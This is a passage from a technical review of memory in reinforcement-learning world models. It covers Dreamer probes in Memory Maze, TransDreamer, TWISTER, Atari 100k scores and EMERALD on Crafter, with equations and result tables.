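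A later result counts against the stronger form of the conjecture. The world model of Samsami and colleagues also reconstructs images, but it uses structured state-space layers instead of a GRU, and it beat IMPALA in all four mazes. A model that learns to predict the whole scene can therefore remember better than IMPALA, although this way of learning may still handicap a GRU.

### Adding a loss for object locations

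A more direct test changes what Dreamer learns to remember while keeping the same recurrent network. Pasukonis and colleagues attached a small network to the RSSM's state and trained it to predict where every object was, including those out of sight. For a maze with $N$ objects, the error at step $t$ is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\hat d_{t,i} - d_{t,i}\big\|^2 ,
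$$

where $d_{t,i}$ is the true position of object $i$ relative to the agent and $\hat d_{t,i}$ is the prediction. An ordinary probe would leave the world model unchanged. In this experiment the gradients flowed back into the RSSM, so it learned to keep the positions in its state.

The true positions served only as training targets, and the agent still had to act on images alone. But they gave it information that the other agents lacked, so the researchers treated it as a diagnostic rather than a competitor on the benchmark.

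The effect was large in all but the smallest maze. In the 11 × 11 maze the score rose from 31.4 to 44.5, level with the human player. In the 13 × 13 maze it rose from 21.4 to 37.3, which closed almost half of the gap to the human. In the largest maze it more than doubled, from 5.6 to 14.7. It rose by only 0.7 in the smallest maze, where there was little room for improvement.

Dreamer's usual objective rarely rewards memory, but the location loss penalises the network at every step for forgetting where an object is. If TBTT carries the object's position into a new 48-step chunk, training can penalise any update in that chunk that corrupts the position, and so teach the network to preserve it.

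Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory was limiting Dreamer's performance. This is probably right, but the loss may also have improved abilities other than memory. The positions are relative to the agent and change whenever it moves or turns, so the network also has to learn to track the agent's motion.

*Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) reports that similar losses helped in another navigation task. Training an ordinary recurrent agent to predict the direction and distance of objects improved it significantly. But the losses also helped an agent that already had a map of the objects it had seen, possibly by improving its spatial reasoning. Some of Dreamer's gain could also come from better spatial reasoning.

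The location-loss experiment appears in the October 2022 preprint. Pasukonis and colleagues left it out of the version published at ICLR 2023, which reports the same game scores.

### Reading the maze from a frozen state

Game scores mix memory with steering and route planning. Probes avoid this by testing directly whether the internal state contains the maze.

For these tests, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps in the smallest maze and another 30,000 in the largest. A scripted policy moved the agent to random points, so the recordings did not favour any particular agent's habits. According to the benchmark's PyPI page, *Memory Maze*, these trajectories contain an average of only one or two rewards each. The models therefore had to learn almost entirely from images and actions.

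After a million training updates, the researchers froze each model and trained a probe with four hidden layers to predict either the wall layout or the object positions from the model's state. The probe also received the agent's true position and orientation, because first-person images don't show how the maze lines up with the grid. They scored only the second half of each trajectory, after the agent had time to explore.

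The table gives the percentage of grid cells that the probe correctly identified as wall or open space, and the root-mean-square error, in grid cells, of its predicted object positions.

| What the probe reads | Walls, 9 × 9 | Walls, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 4.1 | 7.5 |
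| RSSM with blank starting states | 89.0% | 80.0% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| RSSM with TBTT | 94.0% | 80.5% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| GRU with TBTT | 90.0% | 80.2% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Same GRU, trained on the probe's task | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The percentages look high because most cells are easy to guess from the average maze. In the 9 × 9 maze, a probe given only the current image gets about 13 of the 81 cells wrong, while a probe given the state of the RSSM with TBTT gets about five wrong. In the 15 × 15 maze, the errors fall only from 48 to 44 out of 225. So the RSSM's state contains most of the small maze's wall layout but very little of the large one's.

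It contains some information about the objects in the large maze, since the error falls from 7.5 cells to 5.8. But the maze is 15 cells wide and each room is three cells across, so an error of nearly six cells is often too large to identify the right room.

These errors cannot come from drift in imagination, because the RSSM computed every state from real observations. The encoder may never have captured a wall, the recurrent network may have overwritten the information about it, or the model may no longer represent how the current room connects to earlier ones.

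A probe can also mislead if it is too weak or too powerful. A linear probe predicted the walls poorly, and adding layers improved accuracy up to four layers but hardly at all beyond that. When Pasukonis and colleagues applied the four-layer probe to an untrained RSSM, it did only slightly better than the constant guess, so the probe was evidently not reconstructing the maze by itself from information that any recurrent network would contain. A stronger or different probe might still find information that this one missed.

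### Is the recurrent state too small?

An upper limit on the information in the largest maze is easy to calculate. Each of the 225 cells is either wall or open space, which takes one bit. Specifying one of 225 cells for each of the six objects takes another 47 bits:

$$
15 \times 15 \;+\; 6\log_2 225 \;\approx\; 225 + 47 \;=\; 272\ \text{bits}.
$$

The agent's position and its heading to within five degrees would add about 14 bits. The real total is lower, because many cells are predictable. A constant guess gets 78.3% of the cells right, so the wall layout contains at most about 170 bits.

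Dreamer's recurrent state has 2,048 numbers, so storing the maze would require only about one bit for every seven or eight numbers. Even an inefficient encoding, with one number for each cell and two coordinates for each object, would use 237 numbers, or 12% of the state.

Measurements of recurrent networks support this estimate. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) found that GRUs and other common designs can store about one real number from their input history per hidden unit. They also concluded that many reported differences between designs come mainly from how easily the networks train. But their memory test was simpler than a maze. The network had to reproduce one random vector after a delay, whereas Dreamer has to build its map from partial views while new images keep arriving.

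A network with enough memory to store a map may not use it to do so. In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) distinguish memory capacity from memory utilisation and warn that models with similar capacity may use it to very different degrees. Their measurements cover attention and linear recurrent layers, so they do not apply directly to a GRU, but the distinction between capacity and utilisation does.

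Three results from Memory Maze suggest that Dreamer makes poor use of the memory it has. Pasukonis and colleagues tried recurrent states of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 numbers in the 11 × 11 maze and chose 2,048, so doubling the state again evidently brought no benefit. Adding the location loss raised the score in that maze by 13 points without enlarging the state. In the probe experiments, a GRU had an object error of 2.8 cells in the small maze, and training a copy of it on the probe's task reduced the error to 0.5.

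For the medium-sized mazes, the training signal seems to matter much more than capacity. The result on the largest maze is harder to explain. Even with the location loss, Dreamer scored 14.7, less than a quarter of the human score and below IMPALA's 17.7.

One possible reason is that the loss covers objects but not walls. An agent may know that the red object is eight cells to its left and still not know which doorway leads there. Dreamer also has to learn long routes from 15-step rollouts and the critic's estimates, a difficulty that better memory alone may not fix.

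The GRU trained directly on the probe's task also struggled in the large maze, misreading about 26 of the 225 cells and misplacing objects by three cells. Its state was large enough, and its training objective required exactly the right information. Some of the errors may concern rooms the agent had not yet visited, since the recordings were no longer than in the small maze. The rest could come from the GRU's tendency to overwrite old information or from gradients that stop after 48 steps. Separating these causes would require changing the backbone or the length of the training sequences while keeping the rest of the agent the same.

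## TransDreamer: the first transformer in Dreamer's place

*TransDreamer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced DreamerV2's recurrent network with a transformer and changed as little else as possible, which is one way to find out how much of Dreamer's forgetting comes from that network. The paper came out some months before Memory Maze, and its agent was the first model-based reinforcement learning agent built on a transformer.

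### From recurrence to attention

Chen and colleagues call their world model a transformer state-space model, or TSSM. The name follows the RSSM, and the model contains no S4 layers. It differs from the RSSM in two equations:

| | RSSM | TSSM |
|---|---|---|
| History | $h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | $h_t = \mathrm{transformer}(z_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t-1})$ |
| Posterior | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid o_t)$ |

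After the first change, the transformer computes $h_t$ by attending to all earlier latents and actions instead of relying on a single compressed vector. The second change removes the step-by-step dependence that would otherwise prevent parallel training. Adding attention to the RSSM's recurrent update would also have given it direct access to the past, but would have kept that dependence.

Training on a recorded sequence now takes three steps.

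1. The encoder turns every image into a latent, all at the same time.
2. The transformer reads the latents and actions in a single pass and computes every $h_t$, using only the steps before $t$.
3. The prior and the heads then make their predictions as they do in the RSSM.

TransDreamer still imagines trajectories one step at a time, adding each predicted latent and action to the transformer's input sequence. An imagined step can therefore attend directly to a latent that the encoder computed from a real image much earlier in the episode.

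Transformers had a reputation for unstable training in reinforcement learning, especially when rewards are rare. GTrXL adds gates to counter this. Chen and colleagues found that TransDreamer did not need them, because its transformer learns only from predicting images, rewards and episode endings, and its weights stay fixed while the actor and critic train.

### An encoder without history

Removing $h_t$ from the posterior could do harm, because a single image is often ambiguous. If two rooms contain identical bare walls, the new encoder must encode both the same way. The RSSM's encoder also receives $h_t$, so it can represent in $z_t$ which room the agent is in.

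Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, worked out the cost of such an omission. Let $c$ be the inputs that the encoder receives and $m$ the relevant ones that it lacks. The best posterior it can then learn is

$$
q^*(z \mid c) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{m \mid c}[\ln p(z \mid c, m)]\big).
$$

This is a product of the correct answers for the different values of $m$, rather than a mixture of them. If the correct latents for the two rooms lie far apart, a mixture would have a peak at each, but the product has one narrow peak between them, at a value that is unlikely for either room. The rest of the model then learns from these poor latents.

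The problem disappears if $m$ carries no information about $z$ beyond what $c$ provides, which is roughly true when the image alone determines the latent. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that, because the TSSM's full state includes both $h_t$ and $z_t$, $z_t$ can describe just the current image while $h_t$ carries the history. Bayer and colleagues also list near-deterministic environments as a safe case, but near-determinism should help only an encoder that receives the previous latent, and this one does not.

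Removing $h_t$ from the encoder did not harm the agent's performance in two experiments. Chen and colleagues removed it from an ordinary Dreamer agent, kept the GRU, and got about the same learning curve. Samsami and colleagues later repeated the test more thoroughly in DreamerV3. In Memory Maze, the reward stayed level or rose without the connection. Removing the connection also made no difference when they added a loss for object locations, or on standard benchmarks. They conclude that the simpler encoder favours memory, perhaps because it leaves the recurrent network as the only place to store the past.

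In one of Samsami and colleagues' comparisons, the agent without the connection earned more reward but reconstructed images less accurately. When Deng and colleagues gave the encoder of an S4 world model access to the full history, the error of its long imagined sequences fell from 44.0 to 38.0 in a four-room maze and from 224.4 to 171.1 in a ten-room maze. The encoder read the history with its own stack of S4 layers, so it could still train in parallel, but it needed more computation. Chen and colleagues had considered a similar encoder with a second transformer but decided it was too complex.

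### Hidden Order Discovery

Chen and colleagues designed a task called Hidden Order Discovery to test memory. The agent must collect several coloured balls from a room, in an order it can discover only by trial and error. The order and the balls' positions change with every episode.

The agent earns 3 points for collecting a correct ball. If it collects a wrong one, all the others return to their places and it must start again from the first. It earns nothing for collecting a ball a second time, so it cannot gain points by taking the first one repeatedly. Once it completes the order, the balls and rewards reset for another round.

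A random guess at the order of four balls is right one time in 24, so remembering which balls have already failed helps. Even an agent with perfect memory may need up to 14 visits, six to wrong balls and eight to correct ones, because every mistake makes it restart the sequence. Episodes last at most 100 steps, which leaves about seven steps for each of those visits.

In the 2D version, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid and sees only the area in front of it. The 3D version has a larger room and a first-person view. Its "dense" settings keep the balls at least one ball-width apart, and its "sparse" setting keeps them at least three ball-widths apart. The table shows how often, over 1,000 episodes, each trained agent completed the order at least once.

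| Setting | TransDreamer | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, 4 balls | 23% | 7% |
| 2D, 5 balls | 5% | 0% |
| 2D, 6 balls | 1% | 0% |
| 3D, 4 balls, dense | 18% | 10% |
| 3D, 4 balls, sparse | 11% | 1% |
| 3D, 5 balls, dense | 4% | 0% |

With four balls in 2D, TransDreamer's average reward was about 7, or a little over two correct balls, and DreamerV2's was about 4, or a little over one. A complete round is worth 12 points, so TransDreamer must have averaged at most about 5.5 points, or fewer than two balls, in the episodes it did not finish.

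TransDreamer was clearly the better agent, but it still failed most of the time. The tight time limit makes it hard to tell how many of these failures were due to memory. The episodes are also too short to show much about memory over hundreds of steps. The task is hard more because the agent must combine the results of several attempts. Deng and colleagues later tested the TSSM design on sequences of up to 2,000 steps.

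The two agents also differed in rollout length, not just in backbone. TransDreamer imagined each rollout from a single starting state to the end of the episode, while DreamerV2 imagined 30 steps. In this task, an early attempt that fails can still lead to reward much later because it rules out a ball. TransDreamer's actor may have learned from the longer rollouts to use its attempts better, regardless of any difference in memory between the two models.

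### Predicting the rest of an episode

Chen and colleagues also compared the two world models without their agents. They trained both on the same recordings of the 3D task, showed each model the first 60, 70 or 80 steps of a 100-step episode, and had it predict the rest given only the actions. The image error in the table is the mean squared error on the balls, which make up a small part of the picture but matter most for the task. Reward accuracy is the percentage of 3-point rewards that the model predicted to within 0.3 points.

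| Setting | Steps observed | Image error, TransDreamer | Image error, DreamerV2 | Reward accuracy, TransDreamer | Reward accuracy, DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 balls, dense | 60 | 211.2 | 281.9 | 46.9% | 28.2% |
| | 70 | 133.1 | 194.2 | 53.2% | 34.6% |
| | 80 | 69.8 | 110.8 | 73.2% | 50.5% |
| 4 balls, sparse | 60 | 195.5 | 215.8 | 32.4% | 32.0% |
| | 70 | 115.2 | 138.6 | 36.5% | 33.3% |
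| | 80 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 48.6% | 42.3% |
| 5 balls, dense | 60 | 245.2 | 300.9 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| | 70 | 163.1 | 217.0 | 18.1% | 6.2% |
| | 80 | 85.0 | 124.9 | 32.3% | 15.3% |

TransDreamer's model predicted better in every row, although it still missed most of the rewards in the five-ball setting. Both models correctly predicted more than 90% of the steps without a reward.

The improvement from 60 to 80 observed steps does not measure memory alone. A model that has observed 80 steps has more information about the room, but it also has only 20 steps left to predict instead of 40, so its predictions have less time to drift. DreamerV2's reward accuracy in the five-ball setting nevertheless fell when the number of observed steps rose from 60 to 70. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it was not making full use of the extra observations.

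In the sparse setting the models performed similarly, and after 60 steps their reward accuracy was almost identical. Chen and colleagues suggest that the balls came into view less often when they were further apart. Yet in this setting the TransDreamer agent succeeded in 11% of episodes and the DreamerV2 agent in 1%. The small advantage in prediction seems insufficient to explain that gap by itself, which makes it harder to rule out the difference in rollout length as a cause.

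In one pair of five-ball examples, each model observed its own agent complete the order once and then imagined a second round. TransDreamer's model correctly predicted the collection of the balls and their rewards. DreamerV2's model predicted a red ball first instead of a purple one, and later a dark green ball, a colour that does not exist in the environment. The wrong first ball could be forgetting, while the nonexistent colour looks more like drift.

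### Slower learning on simple tasks

Chen and colleagues also ran both agents on a few simple Atari games and simulated control tasks in which the last few steps contain nearly everything the agent needs. TransDreamer eventually reached scores similar to Dreamer's but usually took longer. But on Cheetah Run, in which a simulated animal learns to run, TransDreamer learned faster and did slightly better.

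The TransDreamer paper describes the slower learning as expected, because a recurrent network's built-in preference for recent steps suits these tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately. TransDreamer also trained on fewer imagined rollouts per update because of the transformer's memory requirements, and either difference could have slowed its learning.

### Repeating the swap in DreamerV3

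*TransDreamerV3* (Dongare, Kharel and colleagues, 2025) puts a transformer into the newer DreamerV3. To fit the existing code, it uses a much simpler design that attends only to the previous recurrent state and action. It can't look up anything from further back, so older information still has to be carried in a state that the network rewrites at every step, as in the RSSM.

The modified agent did better than DreamerV3 in three of the four environments they compared:

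- **Freeway:** It earned its first reward after 3 million steps, compared with 12 million for DreamerV3. The original TransDreamer needed less than 1 million.
- **Pong:** It overtook DreamerV3 after 2.3 million steps.
- **Crafter:** It clearly outperformed DreamerV3 in this survival game.
- **Boxing:** It did not beat DreamerV3, and the original TransDreamer did best.

Dongare and colleagues also tried to compare the agents in Minecraft, but software errors prevented it.

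These results suggest that attention has an advantage over the GRU's gates even when both use only recent information. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a four-person project with limited computing resources that trained for different lengths of time on different tasks and reported no repeated runs. The Freeway result is especially uncertain because a random policy scores zero in that game, so when the first reward arrives may depend heavily on luck. Since the design has no direct access to older steps, the study provides no evidence about whether a transformer gives DreamerV3 a longer memory.

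Burchi and Timofte (2025) provide a stronger test in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their agent, TWISTER, combines a full TSSM with DreamerV3's method of training the actor and critic. They ran it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game and five random seeds. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

With ordinary next-step prediction, the TSSM averaged 112%, and Burchi and Timofte report similar results for DreamerV3's RSSM. They then added an objective that trains the model to pick out the correct future latent, up to ten steps ahead, from a large set of candidates. This raised the TSSM's average to 162%, compared with 121% for the RSSM with the same objective. The TSSM therefore did not have to learn more slowly than the RSSM, but it gained a clear advantage only with the harder prediction task.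 These games mostly require little memory, but in the largest Memory Maze, Burchi and colleagues later measured a score of 23.1 for TWISTER, nearly four times DreamerV3's.

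## Atari and Crafter: strong transformer scores that say little about memory

Transformer world models' Atari scores rose for several years before TWISTER reached 162%. Most of these agents attend directly to only about a second of play, so their scores are weak evidence of memory over hundreds of steps. The survival game Crafter seems to be a better test, but experiments on it don't separate the effect of memory from that of other improvements.

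### The Atari 100k benchmark

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 Atari 2600 games. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each game, and every action lasts four frames, so it has a little under two hours of play to learn from. Atari agents without this limit usually train for 50 million steps, 500 times as many (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, 2022).

Game scores have very different scales, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

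$$
\text{normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}
$$

The usual summary is the mean over all 26 games, which a few games can dominate. In Boxing, for example, the human player wins by 12 points and DreamerV3 by 78. DreamerV3's normalised score is therefore about 650%, which adds 25 percentage points to its mean.

Most Atari games require little memory beyond the few frames that show how objects are moving. Robine, Höftmann and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*, note that agents without a world model already play most of them well from a stack of recent frames. They relied on this when they designed their own agent, TWM, whose policy receives a latent computed from the last four frames but not the transformer's hidden state. The transformer can therefore help the policy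 only by making the imagined experience it trains on more realistic.

Private Eye may be an exception that does test memory, because the player has to find stolen objects and return them to the right places. None of the agents in the table below reaches 12% of the human level in this game, but exploration may be a bigger obstacle than memory. When Micheli and colleagues gave their agent 10 million steps instead of 100,000, it still scored only 100 points, compared with 69,571 for a human.

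### Five transformer agents

The agents' scores are hard to interpret because the agents differ in several ways at once. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, compared the settings of the first three and found that they use two to ten layers and sequences of 16 to 64 steps.

The table uses the game scores that Burchi and Timofte compiled for the TWISTER paper. The last column is a new calculation from the same scores that leaves out Gopher and Breakout, the two games in which one of these agents exceeded 1,000%.

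| Agent | What represents a frame | Mean | Median | Mean without Gopher and Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 1 latent | 112% | 49% | 111% |
| IRIS | 16 tokens | 105% | 29% | 98% |
| TWM | 1 latent | 96% | 51% | 98% |
| STORM | 1 latent | 127% | 58% | 120% |
| Δ-IRIS | 4 tokens | 139% | 53% | 96% |
| TWISTER | 1 latent | 162% | 77% | 128% |

DreamerV3's score varies somewhat between sources. *HarmonyDream* (2023) lists the original results separately from a reproduction and attributes a slight difference in normalised score mainly to the game Crazy Climber. The transformer papers generally compare their agents with the 112% score in the table.

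The **IRIS** encoder divides each frame into a 4 × 4 grid and replaces each cell's features with the closest of 512 learned vectors. The resulting 16 tokens can hold at most 16 × 9 = 144 bits. A transformer then predicts the next frame one token at a time. Its context covers 20 steps, or about 1.3 seconds of play, and its imagined rollouts also last 20 steps. The actor learns from the reconstructed images and has its own LSTM, which processes the 20 previous frames before each rollout begins.

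The small number of tokens per frame limited IRIS. In Alien, the reconstructed images often left out the player or put rewards in the wrong place. When Micheli and colleagues used 64 tokens per frame, the score rose from 420 to 570 in Alien, from 854 to 1,890 in Asterix and from 53 to 283 in Bank Heist. The number of steps in the window stayed the same, so these gains came from encoding each frame in more detail.

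**TWM** uses a latent like Dreamer's, with 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. Its transformer receives three tokens per step, for the latent, the action and the reward. The window is 16 steps and the imagination horizon is 15. Robine and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one imagined sequence in the game Assault. Much of the weight was on the current action and the last three states, with some on two earlier rewards. In an ablation on three games, feeding predicted rewards back into the transformer improved some scores significantly and left others about the same.

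STORM combines the latent and the action into a single token per step. Zhang et al. (2023), in *STORM*, reported a mean of 126.7% after 4.3 hours of training on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. IRIS needed about three and a half days per run on a more powerful card. STORM trains on sequences of 64 steps, about four seconds of play, and its imagined rollouts are also short. A later variant, GIT-STORM, keeps the transformer but improves how the model samples the next latent. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) presents this as a way to make predictions more accurate, not to extend memory.

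**Δ-IRIS** uses fewer tokens than IRIS. Its encoder receives the previous image and action along with the new image, so it needs only four tokens per frame to describe what has changed. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) explains that the transformer also receives continuous "I-tokens", which carry information about the frame that the change tokens omit. The agent scored 302 points in Breakout, ten times the human score, which accounts for 40 percentage points of its 139% mean. Without Gopher and Breakout, Δ-IRIS falls below DreamerV3.

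**TWISTER** returns to one latent per frame. Each of its four transformer layers attends to only eight steps, or about half a second. Passing information from layer to layer extends the range to only about 32 steps. TWISTER imagines 15 steps ahead, as DreamerV3 does. Its main innovation is the contrastive loss.

### TWISTER's contrastive loss

Burchi and Timofte argue that predicting the next latent is too easy to make good use of a transformer. Across the 26 games, each latent was very similar to the next, so a model can do well by predicting little change. Their loss requires the model to pick out how the game will look several steps later from many similar moments.

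1. At step $t$ of a recorded sequence, the model computes its state $s_t$, which consists of $h_t$ and $z_t$.
2. For each offset $k$, a small network $p_k$ receives this state and the recorded actions from step $t$ to step $t+k$. It outputs a vector of 512 numbers, which serves as the prediction.
3. The encoder computes latents from randomly cropped and resized versions of all the images in the batch. A batch has 16 sequences of 64 steps, so there are 1,024 candidates. A second network, $q_k$, converts each latent into a vector of 512 numbers.
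4. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well a candidate matches the prediction. Training raises this value for the correct candidate relative to the other 1,023.

With $Z'$ for the full set of candidates and $K = 10$, the loss at step $t$ is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpc}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}
\ln\frac{\exp\big(q_k(z'_{t+k})\cdot p_k(s_t, a_{t:t+k})\big)}
{\sum_{z'\in Z'}\exp\big(q_k(z')\cdot p_k(s_t, a_{t:t+k})\big)} .
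$$

A model that can't distinguish the candidates gives each a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ nats. To do better, it has to predict details that distinguish one moment from another. Many of the wrong candidates come from the same sequence as the right one and may differ from it only in the position of a ball or an enemy. Missing a ball that covers a few pixels barely raises the image loss but can greatly raise the contrastive loss.

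Cropping makes the task harder, because the model can't rely on one landmark that may be missing from the cropped image. Without cropping, the mean score fell from 162% to 120%. Removing the future actions lowered the mean to 111%, about the same as having no contrastive loss, because the model then can't determine which of several possible futures happened. Predicting ten steps (0.67 seconds) ahead worked best, and extending the predictions to 15 steps lowered the scores.

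This loss trains the model to predict further ahead, which is different from remembering further back. Like Dreamer's dynamics loss, it rewards memory only when the past helps predict what comes next, which may happen less often in Atari than in a maze. But it lacks the 1-nat floor in Dreamer's loss, which can hide small benefits of memory. So it could encourage memory in a maze even if it mainly improves how the model represents small objects in Atari.

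### Where the Atari gains came from

The transformer's mean score was 162%, compared with 121% for DreamerV3's RSSM with the same contrastive loss. Most of that lead comes from Gopher, where the transformer scored 22,234 points and the RSSM 3,318. Without Gopher and Breakout, the means are 128% and 120%. The medians are also close, at 77% and 69%.

Gopher also accounts for about three quarters of the contrastive loss's improvement to the transformer's mean score. But the loss also raised the median from 44% to 77%, so it helped on more than one game. On 20 simulated control tasks, it raised the average score from 728.7 to 801.8, compared with 739.6 for DreamerV3. These tasks require little memory, so the improvement probably comes from better representations.

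Recurrent agents have made similar gains without a new backbone. *HarmonyDream* rebalances the parts of DreamerV3's loss and reports a mean of 136.5%, higher than STORM's. It matched or beat DreamerV3 in 23 of the 26 games.

Even a model with little memory can do well on Atari 100k. DIAMOND, which generates future frames by diffusion, gradually turning random noise into an image, averaged 146% on the benchmark, more than every transformer agent in the table except TWISTER. Yet its developers reported that early experiments in Crafter went badly because DIAMOND lacked an effective memory module. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent diffusion agent that generates several future frames in parallel. It maintained its performance on a subset of the Atari games with half the usual number of denoising steps. This reduces the computation needed for imagination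 but does not test memory.

Kim studied how the size of a transformer world model affects its predictions when the rest of the design is fixed. For each game, a trained expert recorded 100,000 steps, taking mostly random actions at first and mostly its own actions later. On each recording, Kim trained models with 2 to 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters) and measured their prediction error on held-out data.

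Larger models did better in 12 games, including Assault and Boxing. In six others, including Alien, Breakout and Gopher, larger models eventually overfitted and made worse predictions. Six games, including Freeway, showed almost no benefit beyond a small model. In the remaining two, Pong and Qbert, performance got worse as the models grew and then recovered. A performance difference between two published agents may therefore depend partly on whether their sizes suit particular games.

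Kim also trained a single model on all 26 games, at sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters. Once the model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger did not increase the prediction error in any game. But a model of the same size trained on only one game predicted that game better.

Policies trained inside the best single-game models recovered a median of 77% of the expert's advantage over random play. This figure isn't comparable with the human-normalised scores above, because the recordings came from an expert trained for up to about 100 million steps. The policies acted on stacks of recent frames. The single-game models all had a context of 144 steps, so the study tested the effect of depth but not of longer memory.

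On Atari, the clearest gains come from more detailed frames, better losses and model sizes that suit the game. None of these experiments shows a gain from remembering further back.

### Crafter and EMERALD

Crafter is a 2D survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent sees a small part of the map from above and its own inventory. It has 17 actions and can unlock 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to making iron tools and finding a diamond. It earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health changes.

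The Crafter score combines the success rates $s_i$ of the 22 achievements, measured in per cent:

$$
\text{score} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1
$$

Because of the logarithm, raising the success rate on a difficult achievement from 0% to 10% adds far more to the score than raising it on an easy one from 80% to 90%.

In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) introduced EMERALD, the first agent to beat human experts on the Crafter score within 10 million steps. They had noticed that DreamerV3's reconstructed images of Crafter often lacked diamonds and arrows. DreamerV3 compresses a whole image into 32 variables. EMERALD keeps 32 variables for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, so its latent can hold up to 2,560 bits, compared with 160 for DreamerV3.

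Predicting so many variables one by one would be slow, so EMERALD uses MaskGIT, which predicts them all at once, keeps the most certain values and predicts the others again, for three rounds in total. A separate transformer with a 64-step window carries information through time, passing stored attention keys and values from one training batch to the next. Unlike IRIS and Δ-IRIS, EMERALD trains its actor on the model's internal states, so the actor can use any information the transformer retains. The imagination horizon is 15 steps.

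The table shows the overall results after 10 million steps, along with the success rates on four of the harder achievements.

| Player | Score | Average return | Collect iron | Make iron pickaxe | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | 53.0% | 26.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| DreamerV3, 37 million parameters | 34.9% | 14.0 | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
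| DreamerV3, 200 million parameters | 39.6% | 15.4 | 32.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Δ-IRIS | 42.5% | 16.1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EMERALD | 58.1% | 16.8 | 71.2% | 41.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

EMERALD's lead over Δ-IRIS in Crafter score depends almost entirely on two achievements. EMERALD made an iron pickaxe in 41.5% of episodes and an iron sword in 41.6%, while Δ-IRIS almost never made either. If both of EMERALD's rates were zero, its score would be about 41%, slightly below that of Δ-IRIS. Their average returns are much closer, at 16.8 for EMERALD and 16.1 for Δ-IRIS.

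### Does Crafter measure long-term memory?

Burchi and Timofte describe Crafter as a test of long-term memory as well as visual perception. Memory should help, because the map is much larger than the agent's view, and an agent that remembers where it saw water or iron can go straight back. But an agent can also do without much memory. The inventory shows what it has already collected, most resources occur in many places, and the agent can build a new table or furnace if it has lost the old one.

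The Eat Plant achievement involves one of the longest delays. The agent has to plant a sapling, protect it from animals and eat it once it ripens. EMERALD placed a plant in 99.9% of episodes but ate a ripe one in only 0.1%. This may be a failure of credit assignment rather than memory. Either way, these success rates are no evidence that a transformer helps with long delays.

The strongest evidence that memory might have contributed comes from an ablation in which Burchi and Timofte varied both the backbone and the latent:

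| Backbone | Small latent | Grid latent with MaskGIT |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 34.9% | 40.4% |
| Transformer | 31.8% | 58.1% |

With the small latent, the transformer did slightly worse than the RSSM, so changing the backbone alone did not improve performance. With the grid latent, it did much better, even though the two models reconstructed images about equally well. Burchi and Timofte attribute this advantage to the longer context that attention provides. This is plausible because remembering the location of iron is useful only if the model has encoded the iron.

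However, a transformer differs from a GRU in more than its memory. It may be easier to train or better at combining the details of a large latent. Prediction quality also affected the score, which fell from 58.1% to 51.6% when EMERALD kept the same temporal transformer but imagined with a simple linear predictor instead of MaskGIT. The backbones also differ less in average return, which was 16.8 for the transformer and 15.8 for the RSSM.

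Varying only the length of the context window would test memory more directly, but Burchi and Timofte kept it at 64 steps throughout. Their two agents allow a rough comparison on Atari. TWISTER without its contrastive loss averaged 112% with an eight-step window, and EMERALD averaged 134% with a 64-step window. If Gopher and Breakout are left out, TWISTER scores higher, at 118% to EMERALD's 108%. The agents have different latents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window, but it offers no sign that a longer one helps on Atari.

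In Crafter, the improvement from 40.4% to 58.1% remains the best candidate for a gain from longer memory. Testing an EMERALD agent with the same grid latent but a window of only eight steps would help show how much of that gain depends on longer memory. If the agent still scored close to 58%, most of the transformer's advantage would have to come from something else.

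## A controlled comparison of three backbones

Scores in Crafter and Atari depend on the encoder, the actor and exploration as well as on the backbone. In 2023, Deng and colleagues removed much of the influence of these other factors by comparing backbones without policy learning. They trained three world models on the same recorded episodes and tested how well each could predict places it had observed hundreds of steps earlier. One model was an RSSM trained with TBTT. The second used a Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a cache of its past activations. The third was S4WM, their own design, which used S4 layers.

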